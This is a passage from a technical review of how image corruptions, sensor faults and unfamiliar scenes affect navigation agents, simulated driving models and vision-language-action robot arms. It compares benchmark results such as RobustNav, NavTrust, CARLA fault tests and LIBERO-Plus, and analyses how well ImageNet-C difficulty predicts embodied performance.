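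Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested agents on two tasks. In PointNav, the agent receives the coordinates of a goal and has a position sensor and a compass. In ObjectNav, it has none of these aids and must find one of 12 kinds of object, such as a mug or a television, then stop within a metre of the object with it in view. At each step the agent can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or end the episode, and in ObjectNav it can also tilt the camera. The team trained the agents by reinforcement learning on clean images in 60 apartments, then tested them on 1,100 PointNav and 1,095 ObjectNav episodes in 15 other apartments.

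Four of the seven visual corruptions come from Hendrycks and Dietterich: motion blur, defocus blur, speckle noise and spatter. The other three are low light, a cracked lens and a field of view cut from 79 to 39.5 degrees. Among the dynamics corruptions, a constant bias makes every step or turn too long or too short, a random bias varies from step to step, and drift pulls the robot up to 10 degrees to one side as it moves forward. Motor failure disables either left or right turns for the whole episode. As with ImageNet-C, developers are asked not to train on the test corruptions.

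Success rate ignores how the agent reached the goal, so they also report success weighted by path length (SPL):

$$\mathrm{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{l_i}{\max(p_i,\,l_i)}$$

$N$ is the number of episodes, $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $l_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that walks 8 metres to a goal 4 metres away scores 0.5 for that episode. In ObjectNav, the shortest path leads to the nearest suitable object. AI Habitat (2021), which runs a yearly navigation contest, gives the example of an agent that starts beside one chair but stops at a distant one, and so succeeds with a low SPL.

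The table gives success rates, measured at the highest severity for corruptions that have severity levels. The first column gives the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 classifier, whose frozen layers also process the agents' images.

| Corruption | Classifier accuracy (%) | PointNav, camera (%) | PointNav, camera and depth (%) | ObjectNav, camera (%) | ObjectNav, camera and depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
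| None | 69.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 | 35.6 |
| Cracked lens | 57.7 | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 |
| Narrower view | 45.4 | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Low light | 35.8 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Spatter | 19.7 | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 | 21.1 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| Defocus blur | 9.4 | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 | 19.2 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 | 18.6 |

Motion blur barely affects PointNav success, but it lengthens the route. The average efficiency of successful episodes, calculated as SPL divided by the success rate, falls from 84% with clean images to 77% under motion blur.

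Raising the severity level reduced success much more for some corruptions than for others. In three repeated evaluations, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that the camera-only PointNav agent succeeded in 94.6% of episodes at level 3 of defocus blur and 75.8% at level 5. For spatter the figures were 38.4% and 34.6%, so most of the drop in success had already occurred at level 3.

Most dynamics corruptions lowered the PointNav agent's success rate by only a few points, but motor failure cut it to 20.6%, with or without a depth sensor. The agent could still have completed the task in principle, because eleven right turns of 30 degrees leave the robot facing the same way as one left turn, but it had apparently not learned this.

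### Do the corruptions keep their order?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded from these results that visual corruptions affect navigation and classification differently. They did not quantify the difference, but their published figures are enough to calculate it. The calculation below ranks the seven visual corruptions from mildest (1) to most harmful (7) for the classifier and for the two camera-only agents, and squares the difference $d$ between the ranks.

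| Corruption | Classifier rank | PointNav rank | $d^2$ | ObjectNav rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Narrower view | 2 | 6 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Low light | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Spatter | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 1 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Defocus blur | 6 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Speckle noise | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| **Sum** | | | **54** | | **44** |

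Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ items without ties is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

With $n=7$, the denominator is 336, so the rank correlation $\rho$ is $1-324/336$, or 0.04, for PointNav and $1-264/336$, or 0.21, for ObjectNav. A value of 1 would mean the two orders are the same, and 0 would mean they are unrelated. The correlation between the two navigation tasks is higher, at 0.54.

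Seven corruptions and one encoder support only a weak conclusion. A measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. Small differences between corruptions can also change the correlation. In the three repeated evaluations, the cracked lens and spatter swapped places for the ObjectNav agent, which lowers its correlation from 0.21 to 0.11.

The ObjectNav agent with a depth sensor agrees more closely with the classifier, with a correlation of 0.46. If the narrower view is excluded, the other six corruptions rank in exactly the same order of difficulty for both. Excluding it is partly justified because the classifier's test only imitated it by cropping the photographs. But the same exclusion raises the PointNav correlation only to 0.31, and a subset that improves the agreement is easy to find once the results are known. The safest conclusion is that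 the classifier's hardest corruptions were a poor guide to the hardest ones for the camera-only agents, and that the agreement depends on the task and the sensors.

### Depth sensors and combined faults

Adding a depth sensor raised PointNav success under spatter from 33.6% to 98.9%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues think that agents with depth rely much less on the colour image. However, the depth readings in these tests were clean, and with clean depth, speckle noise in the colour image did not lower success. When the researchers added realistic depth noise, success fell to 85.3% with a clean colour image and 75.1% with speckle noise.

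They also tested a few pairs of visual corruptions. The camera-only PointNav agent succeeded in 82.1% of episodes with a cracked lens and 95.7% with motion blur. If the two effects were independent, it should succeed in around 80% of episodes with both, but it succeeded in only 26.0%. A benchmark that applies one corruption at a time would miss this failure, even though a robot with a cracked lens will also get motion blur when it turns.

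Occupancy Anticipation, which won the 2020 Habitat Challenge, builds a map by predicting the layout of its surroundings as it moves. Spatter still cut the success rate of its camera-only version from 88.9% to 47.5% and lengthened the average episode from 241 steps to 728. The version with depth lost nothing to spatter in noise-free conditions. Under the challenge's conditions, which include noise, it succeeded in 65.9% of episodes with the standard image noise and 41.6% with spatter.

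### Collisions and failures to stop

An agent can have a high success rate and still hit things too often to be acceptable on a real robot. With clean images, the camera-only PointNav agent averaged 2.6 failed moves per episode, mostly from bumping into furniture or walls. Under drift, it averaged 11.8, although its success rate was still 95.7%.

Under defocus blur, failed moves rose to 14.6, and the agent's closest approach to the goal averaged 0.97 metres instead of 0.11. The PointNav agent rarely stopped in the wrong place, since its position sensor gave the goal's location, but ObjectNav agents often did. With clean images, the camera-only agent issued 62% of its stop commands when the object was out of range or out of view, and this rose to 79% under defocus blur. It also often failed to stop when it should have.

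Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured the effect of poor stopping by ending each episode automatically as soon as the agent was in the right place. This added 7.1 points to ObjectNav success with clean images and 14.0 under defocus blur. The gap between clean and blurred images shrank from about 26 points to 19, so poor stopping explains roughly a quarter of the loss from blur, and the rest arose on the way to the object. An ImageNet score can't separate these errors because image classification doesn't involve deciding when to stop.

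### Augmentation and adaptation in RobustNav

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried several remedies on the camera-only PointNav agent. One was augmentation, which applied random crops, shifts and colour changes during training. Another was adaptation, in which the agent took about 166,000 steps in the corrupted apartments without any reward. They estimate this would take a small real robot up to 2.4 days. During those steps, the agent's image layers kept training on an extra task with automatically generated labels, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated.

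| Success rate (%) | Clean | Narrower view | Defocus blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.8 | 42.5 | 75.9 | 82.1 | 33.6 |
| Augmentation | 98.5 | 71.7 | 81.3 | 88.4 | 23.9 |
| Rotation task, no adaptation | 98.7 | 45.0 | 32.2 | 67.1 | 23.5 |
| Rotation task, with adaptation | 94.6 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Action task, with adaptation | 37.3 | 32.9 | 41.0 | 57.9 | 14.2 |
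| Fine-tuning with rewards | – | 72.9 | 97.2 | 96.5 | 91.8 |

Augmentation helped most when the field of view was narrower, perhaps because random cropping resembles that corruption, but it lowered performance under spatter. Adaptation through the rotation task nearly doubled success under spatter compared with standard training, but lowered it with a cracked lens. Adaptation through the action task, in which the agent predicts which move led from one image to the next, reduced success even on clean images, from 98.5% to 37.3%.

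The last row is an upper bound, since a robot in a customer's home would receive no reward signal for reaching the goal. The spattered images contained enough information for a success rate of 91.8%, so the agent failed mostly because it had not learned to use that information. Schneider and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about classifiers when they recalculated batch normalisation values.

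### Two contest agents from 2021

Rajic (2022), in *Robustness of Embodied Point Navigation Agents*, tested two agents from the 2021 Habitat Challenge under a wider mix of faults. Of the 42 configurations, 17 had only visual corruptions, five had only dynamics corruptions and 20 had both. According to Rajic's project page, both agents failed under colour changes, a 50-degree field of view, random image shifts and doubled movement noise. VO2021 performed well under low light, motion blur, defocus blur and speckle noise, while the UCU MLab team's agent failed under moderate and severe speckle noise.

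Rajic credits VO2021's visual odometry module, which estimates the robot's movement from its images and which its developers designed to be robust. This is plausible, but the agents also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect.

A narrower view was also among the worst conditions for RobustNav's camera-only PointNav agent and its ObjectNav agent with depth, yet it was the second-mildest for the classifier. Cropping a photograph usually leaves its subject recognizable, but a navigating agent judges distances and directions from where things appear in the image. Narrowing or shifting the view changes those positions without making the image less clear. This may be one reason ImageNet-C, which includes no such shift in view, predicts navigation performance poorly.

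### NavTrust: colour, depth and instructions

*NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to seven newer agents. Three follow written directions through simulated buildings and four search for objects. The benchmark has eight corruptions of the colour image, four of the depth image and five of the instructions. It sets the intensity at 0.5 or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the dataset. The main score, the performance retention score (PRS), is the average share of an agent's clean success rate that remains under corruption. *NavTrust* also computes PRS with SPL in place of success rate.

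VLFM, an object-search agent that combines a map with a vision-language model, was the most robust to corrupted colour images, with a PRS of 0.94. NaVid and Uni-NaVid, which use only the colour image, scored 0.62 and 0.64 on one of the instruction datasets. But random noise on the depth image cut VLFM's success rate from 50% to 0%, and cut the rate of L3MVN, another agent with a depth map, from 50% to 2%. WMNav's rate fell only from 55% to 49%. How agents rank when one sensor is corrupted is therefore a poor guide to how they rank when another is.

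Jiang and colleagues think how an agent uses depth matters more than whether it has a depth sensor. WMNav makes most of its decisions from a colour panorama and uses depth only to project them into space. But this can't be the whole explanation, because ETPNav chooses its intermediate goals from depth alone, and its success rate fell only from 56% to 53% on one dataset under the same noise.

Coarser depth readings barely harmed L3MVN or VLFM, but they lowered ETPNav's success rate from 65% to 48% on the other dataset. Engineers who round depth values to save bandwidth could therefore see little effect on one robot and about a quarter fewer successes on another.

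Writing important words in capitals, a mild instruction corruption, changed success by at most two points. Masking words with low relevance to the route was more harmful, and masking all of them made the agents move almost at random. The full mask evidently removes information the agents need, so the loss may reflect missing directions more than a lack of robustness. Rewriting instructions in a formal or professional style also lowered success, though a person could still follow the rewritten versions.

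The researchers compared four remedies. Three of them were meant for corrupted images, and they tested these on ETPNav.

| Remedy for ETPNav | PRS, colour corruptions | PRS, depth corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new corruption in every frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one corruption per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same at higher intensity | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Teacher-student distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
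| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

In distillation, a network already trained on corrupted images guides a second one. Adapters, which are small trainable layers inside an otherwise frozen encoder, raised the PRS on depth from 0.62 to 0.89. They did badly on the colour image, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a mismatch with the encoder.

Training with the same corruption for a whole episode gave better average results than changing it in every frame. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this lets ETPNav update its map consistently, which would fit the prediction that persistence matters. However, the individual results are too uneven to confirm it. Under depth noise, success was 59% after per-episode training and 33% after per-frame training, but with missing depth data, per-frame training did better, at 51% compared with 25%.

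These remedies also trained the agent on the kinds of corruption used in the test, which ImageNet-C and RobustNav discourage. The scores therefore show only how well ETPNav can be trained to handle known kinds of corruption.

The fourth remedy was a language model that rewrites the instruction before the agent receives it. A fine-tuned Llama 3.2 raised the PRS on corrupted instructions by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, given a written prompt, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20 respectively. The study also includes a short test on a real robot.

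### Broken cameras in simulated traffic

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) listed how each part of a camera can fail. For example, a lens can crack or ice over, and an image sensor can develop dead pixels. They wrote software to imitate these faults and applied it to every frame that a driving agent received in CARLA. The agent drove the same 150 routes with a clean camera and with each of 31 fault settings, for 4,800 runs in all. A run ended at the first collision.

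| Runs with a collision (%) | Sunny | Cloudy and wet | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean camera | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Banding (faint parallel lines) | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Strong noise | 33.3 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Blur | 47.1 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| Black image | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| White image | 98.0 | 96.1 | 95.8 |

A few runs succeeded even with a black image because the car drove straight ahead on an empty road. Runs with a black image thus give a baseline for how much driving a route depends on the camera, as Saxena and colleagues' tests without an image do for vision-language models. Most collisions happened in turns.

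The effect of some faults depended considerably on the weather. Too much brightness led to collisions in 68.6% of sunny runs but in fewer than a third of the others, where the images were already dark. One kind of ice on the lens caused three collisions in sunshine and 22 in the two wet conditions. The same software severity level can therefore affect driving differently depending on the weather.

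Ceccarelli and Secci also ran six object detectors on recorded street images with the same faults. Banding and a few dead pixels did little harm in these open-loop tests, and they were also the mildest faults in the closed-loop tests. Ceccarelli and Secci count runs that timed out as safe failures because the car did not hit anything, which understates the danger of a car stopping permanently in traffic.

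### When one of two sensors fails

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) corrupts the camera, the lidar or both while models drive long routes in CARLA. The eight camera faults include mud on the lens, low light, motion blur and ghost images. The usual measure is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. A car that completes 80% of a route with a factor of 0.6 scores 48.

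| Driving score | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for both sensors | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Tao and colleagues' model | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With a corrupted camera, a camera-only model scored 18.4, so adding an intact lidar with equal weight did not help. The difference of about four points is smaller than the variation between runs, but a clean second sensor should have produced a clear gain. TransFuser learns which parts of the two inputs to combine. Tao and colleagues' model also estimates how reliable each region of each input is and gives less weight to damaged regions. It was trained on the same types of fault, though with different routes and severities, so part of its lead may come from familiarity with those faults.

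They also noticed that the type of fault affected how the baseline model failed. Faults that covered the whole image, such as low light or motion blur, tended to make the car leave the road, whereas a local patch of mud led to collisions. This observation comes from watching the runs, not from counting failures. The difference would matter for safety, but an average score puts leaving an empty road and hitting a pedestrian on the same scale.

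As with the relative mCE, a weak model can look robust. *S-RAF* (2024), another framework for testing CARLA agents with noisy sensors, reports good robustness figures for an agent called LBC, which completed only 28% of each route on average. Camera noise did more damage than noise in any other sensor tested.

### Gaussian noise and the order of driving models

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent driving models under Gaussian noise at severity level 5. It used ten routes from Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark, and also tested a method that adapts the models as they drive.

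| Model | Driving score, clean | Driving score, noise | Driving score, noise and adaptation | Successful routes, clean to noise | Routes with collisions, clean to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 | 68.6 | 74.2 | 7 to 4 | 2 to 4 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 | 40.6 | 45.3 | 6 to 1 | 2 to 8 |
| TransFuser++ | 73.4 | 50.0 | 59.3 | 4 to 2 | 3 to 7 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.3 | 38.7 | 43.7 | 3 to 3 | 5 to 7 |
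| TCP-traj | 54.6 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 2 to 2 | 6 to 7 |

SparseDriveV2 ranked second on clean images and fourth under noise, while TCP-traj rose from last to second. With only ten routes, a single collision changes a rate by ten percentage points, so the exact order is uncertain. SparseDriveV2 also lost half its driving score, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The adaptation method changes about 0.1% of a model's parameters during the drive. It pushes the model toward more confident predictions about the scene, and it compares the car's current position with the position the model predicted a moment earlier. It keeps a change only if the change reduces the error in predicted position. Driving scores rose for all five models, but where Fang and colleagues tried several settings, they report the best result, which makes the method look better than it is.

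The feedback signal means something different in closed-loop tests. In Fang and colleagues' open-loop tests, a human driver steered the car, so its actual position carried information about good driving. In CARLA the model steers, so if it plans to leave the road and then does, its prediction is correct. The position error can still detect a plan the car couldn't follow, but not a bad plan that it followed. The six models in the open-loop tests were also different from the five in CARLA, so we can't tell from this study whether a model's open-loop loss predicts its closed-loop loss.

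### Clean images, unfamiliar scenes

Driving models can fail just as badly without image corruption. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a vehicle parked at an odd angle. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones.

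PlanT 2.0 received exact object positions from the simulator instead of camera images, so image corruptions could not affect it. Its score still fell from 85.0% to 58.0% on unfamiliar routes, the largest relative loss of the seven. A hand-written driver with similar information fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the routes were passable and PlanT's errors must have come from its decisions. For example, it often failed to stop when hay bales or trucks blocked the whole road.

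Ceccarelli and Secci repeated the same route with and without the corruption, which separates such errors from visual ones. A model that is robust to noise may not be robust to unfamiliar routes. SimLingo had the highest driving score in noise of Fang and colleagues' five models, but its success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0% on the unfamiliar routes, the largest relative loss among the camera-only models.

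## Simulated manipulation: vision-language-action models under corruption

A robot arm, like a simulated car, can fail because its images are damaged or because the scene is unfamiliar. Most simulated tests of these problems use LIBERO, a collection of 130 tabletop tasks in which a Franka arm, a common research robot, follows a written instruction. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are, LIBERO-Object varies which object the arm must pick up, and LIBERO-Goal varies what the arm must do. LIBERO-Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks with several steps.

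Clean LIBERO scores are no longer very informative about the best models. Developers fine-tune a VLA on demonstrations of the tasks and test it from a fixed set of starting scenes. Several VLAs now succeed in about 97% of episodes, and *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026) examines how much of that success a program could achieve just by retrieving demonstrations. Some models reach similar scores without training on robot data before fine-tuning. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, LIBERO therefore can't show what such training adds.

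### ImageNet-C's corruptions during an episode

Fu and colleagues used the imagecorruptions library to corrupt the images while the simulated arm worked. They applied ImageNet-C's 15 main corruptions and its four extra ones at severity levels 3 to 5, and ran 500 episodes per suite for each setting. Glass blur takes so long to compute that they tested it only on LIBERO-Spatial. The table gives success rates averaged over the corruptions.

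| Model (parameters) | Long, clean (%) | Long, level 3 | Long, level 4 | Long, level 5 | Spatial, level 5 | Object, level 5 | Goal, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (7 billion) | 55.5 | 20.5 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 2.7 | 16.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (7 billion) | 94.4 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 40.3 | 72.1 | 52.8 | 70.3 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ (3 billion) | 92.0 | 76.1 | 65.6 | 47.7 | 62.4 | 76.4 | 64.2 |
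| VLA-Adapter (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 63.5 | 41.0 | 26.2 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 47.3 |
| StableVLA (0.5 billion) | 93.6 | 76.3 | 62.4 | 45.3 | 82.0 | 70.2 | 71.9 |

OpenVLA-OFT and VLA-Adapter both succeed in 94.4% of LIBERO-Long episodes with clean images. At corruption level 5, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 40.3% and VLA-Adapter in 26.2%. Each level 5 average covers 9,000 episodes, so the 14-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

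The averages don't show how much the results vary between corruptions. OpenVLA succeeds in 80.0% of clean LIBERO-Spatial episodes. At level 3, it succeeds in 74.6% of episodes in fog but in none under defocus blur. The two corruptions are about equally hard for AlexNet, so its scores don't predict this difference. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA with a different fine-tuning method, succeeds in 90.4% of episodes in fog and 85.6% under defocus blur.

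The same corruption can also affect two suites very differently. Under the strongest zoom blur, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeds in 97.4% of episodes on LIBERO-Object and 1.0% on LIBERO-Long.

Success rates do not always fall as severity rises. VLA-Adapter's success rate on LIBERO-Object in snow is 63.0% at level 3, 7.6% at level 4 and 59.2% at level 5. $\pi_{0.5}$'s score of 8.2% on LIBERO-Goal under level 3 brightness looks like a misprint, because the model scores about 97% at the two stronger levels. If the correct figure is 98.2%, its average on that suite at level 3 is 92.2% instead of 87.2%, and StableVLA's lead shrinks from six points to one.

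### Blur harms the arm more than noise

The published results let us check whether the corruptions that are hardest for a classifier are also hardest for the arm. The table compares a ResNet-50's mean error, calculated from its published ImageNet-C scores, with success on LIBERO-Long averaged over levels 3 to 5.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 error (%) | OpenVLA-OFT success (%) | $\pi_{0.5}$ success (%) |
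|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 32 | 91.0 | 92.4 |
| JPEG compression | 47 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| Fog | 54 | 63.5 | 71.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 55 | 58.3 | 88.9 |
| Pixelation | 55 | 88.8 | 77.6 |
| Contrast | 61 | 69.3 | 81.9 |
| Motion blur | 61 | 21.1 | 28.4 |
| Defocus blur | 62 | 33.0 | 3.7 |
| Frost | 62 | 61.6 | 59.3 |
| Zoom blur | 64 | 35.5 | 20.6 |
| Snow | 68 | 41.9 | 68.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 71 | 45.3 | 58.2 |
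| Shot noise | 73 | 46.7 | 63.9 |
| Impulse noise | 77 | 49.0 | 60.3 |

The rank correlation between how difficult each corruption is for the classifier and for the policy is 0.63 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.66 for $\pi_{0.5}$, much higher than the 0.04 and 0.21 for RobustNav's camera-only agents. But with 14 corruptions, a measured correlation of 0.63 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9. The two policies' difficulty rankings correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.83.

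Noise and blur account for most of the difference between the classifier's results and the policies'. The three noises are the hardest of these corruptions for the ResNet-50, whereas motion, defocus and zoom blur are the hardest for all five policies. Blur may be harder for the policies because an arm needs sharp edges to place its gripper, while a classifier can often recognise a blurred cat. Noise that changes in every frame may also partly average out over an episode, as the theory of feedback predicts. But the policies' image encoders differ from the ResNet-50 and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't show that feedback is the cause.

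### How StableVLA filters the image features

Fu and colleagues found that corruption changed a VLA's internal features a great deal at the projector, between the image encoder and the language model. They replaced VLA-Adapter's projector with one that compares the feature channels. Let $X$ hold the features, with one row per image patch and one column per channel. The new part computes a matrix of how strongly the channels vary together across the patches, and turns each entry into a gate between 0 and 1:

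$$A=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\tau\,(XW)^{\top}X\big),\qquad Z=\mathrm{MLP}(X)+\tanh(\lambda)\,V\!A$$

$W$ and $\tau$ are learned, $V$ is a transformed copy of the features, and MLP is the ordinary projector, kept to preserve fine detail. $\lambda$ sets how much of the filtered signal the network adds. The idea is that random noise in one channel should not vary together with channels that describe objects, so its gate should be near zero. In the published formula, however, a covariance of zero gives a gate of 0.5, so the gate would halve unrelated noise rather than remove it.

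Removing the ordinary projector lowered average success on corrupted LIBERO images from 79.1% to 76.0%. Replacing the sigmoid with a softmax, which makes the channels compete for weight, lowered it to 62.8%. Fu and colleagues take the second result as confirmation that independent gates filter noise better. But the softmax version was already worse on clean images, with 89.6% success instead of 96.6%. On LIBERO-Object, where its clean score was nearly normal, it averaged 70.4% at level 5, about the same as StableVLA's 70.2%.

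The comparison with VLA-Adapter may also overstate the adapter's effect. On LIBERO, Fu and colleagues compared StableVLA with VLA-Adapter's released models, so differences in training could account for part of the gap. On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, they retrained VLA-Adapter. The CALVIN score is the average number of tasks the arm completes in a chain of five. StableVLA raised this from 2.56 to 2.77 at level 3 and from 1.44 to 1.51 at level 5, a much smaller gain than on LIBERO.

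### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved the outside camera, started the arm in a different pose, reworded the instruction, and altered the lighting, the background textures and the layout of the objects. They also degraded the images, in a seventh category called "sensor noise", which contains motion, Gaussian, zoom and glass blur, and fog, but no random noise. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of change lowered the success rates of ten models.

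| Model | Clean success (%) | Camera | Start pose | Language | Light | Background | Sensor noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 49.7 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 57.2 | 44.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.4 | 59.9 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 78.5 | 51.6 | 22.1 | 27.1 | 2.8 | 43.9 | 23.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | 97.6 | 39.7 | 67.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 21.3 | 24.4 |
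| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 78.4 | 87.6 | 33.2 | 14.6 | 15.7 | 14.8 | 23.8 |
| $\pi_0$-fast | 85.5 | 19.1 | 60.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | 17.8 | 9.7 | 15.2 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 83.9 | 46.8 | 20.9 | 56.9 | 37.4 | 70.3 | 24.0 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 78.8 | 48.9 | 34.9 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 39.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 90.9 | 44.9 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 15.2 | 69.9 | 60.9 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 39.2 | 60.8 | 17.4 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 23.7 | 21.0 |

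Moving the camera reduced performance more than sensor noise did for all ten models, and changing the start pose did so for seven. The size of these gaps depends on the strengths that Fei and colleagues chose, because there is no common unit for comparing an amount of blur with, for example, 30 degrees of camera rotation. They moved the camera to as much as twice its usual distance and swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, which many engineers would consider a large change.

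Newer models score much higher on LIBERO-Plus. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) gives averages of 85.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 83.9% for VLANeXt, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT in the original study. VLANeXt's developers chose its design by comparing LIBERO-Plus scores, so the benchmark no longer tests that model under unfamiliar conditions. *Is Success All You Need?* also checks successful episodes for worse behaviour, which a success rate doesn't measure.

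Training on similar changes helps too. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes, which raised its average success rate from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, although the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only five degrees. The new data contained no altered start poses, and success under that change remained low, at 30.3%.

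### Difficulty levels based on four models

For the final benchmark, Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 altered tasks, removed those that all or nearly all of their models solved, and kept 10,030. This filtering changed OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in each category by no more than six points. They then sorted the tasks into five levels by how many of four reference models (OpenVLA-OFT, $\pi_0$, $\pi_0$-fast and UniVLA) solved them, from level 1, which all four solved, to level 5, which none did.

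This method is a reasonable way to find hard tasks, but the levels don't measure the strength of a change. A level 5 camera position isn't necessarily farther from the original than a level 2 position. In ImageNet-C, each level has fixed corruption parameters, so an engineer can look up the amount of blur at which a policy starts to fail.

The levels also distort comparisons with the four reference models. Suppose five equally good models each solve a random half of the tasks, and four of them define the levels. Those four score 100% at level 1 and 0% at level 5 by definition. The fifth scores 50% at both levels, so it looks far worse than the other four on easy tasks and far better on hard ones. Averages over all levels don't have this problem.

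Fixing the corruption parameters for each severity level doesn't guarantee that higher levels are harder. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the VLA GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 61.5%, 67.0% and 65.0% of episodes as image compression increased over three levels. Extra objects on the table seemed to help, with success rising from 72.0% to 81.5%. Shifting the camera had a clearer effect, with success falling from 63.0% to 46.0% and then to 29.0%.

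The benchmarks also number their severity levels differently. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses LIBERO-Plus's blur settings at a severity labeled level 5 in the paper. For Gaussian blur, this level is a standard deviation of 5 pixels, half the largest value in LIBERO-Plus.

### Black frames and the wrist camera

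Fei and colleagues noticed that several models lost only about ten points under changed lighting, so they checked whether those models were using their cameras. When every frame was black, success fell almost to zero. When only the outside camera was black, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. The wrist camera evidently provides enough information for many tasks.

A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained without the wrist camera succeeded in 95.3% of clean tests, close to the standard model's 97.1%. When the outside camera was moved, its success rate fell to 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the standard model. Under changed lighting, it succeeded 68.2% of the time and the standard model 85.8%. The wrist camera therefore helps much more when the outside camera's view is disturbed than in clean tests.

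Part of this protection comes from the benchmark's design, since LIBERO-Plus applies its blur and fog only to the outside camera, as Lee and colleagues point out. They tested SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO-Long with corruption that began partway through each episode. It succeeded in 54.0% of episodes when the wrist image stayed clean and 43.9% when both images were corrupted. A smear on one lens resembles the first case, but fog in the room would affect both cameras.

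### Instructions that the models ignore

Rewording the instructions lowered the models' success rates by an average of 25.3 points, the second-smallest drop of the seven. To test whether this relatively small drop reflected good language skills, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate barely changed on LIBERO-Object and fell by a large amount only on LIBERO-Long.

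When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, for example butter instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and in most of the cases examined, the arm picked up the original object. The small loss from rewording the instruction is therefore poor evidence of robustness, because rewording can't much affect a model that doesn't use the instruction. Similarly, blurring the picture can't much affect a vision-language model that guesses from the question.

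The models also seem to memorise positions. Extra objects on the table did little harm to several of them, but moving the target object caused much larger losses. *Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), another modified version of LIBERO, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ dropped to 0% when objects were moved slightly from their training positions. A policy that has memorised where the bowl stands relies less on its camera images, so it could tolerate moderate blur in the familiar scene and still fail when someone moves the bowl.

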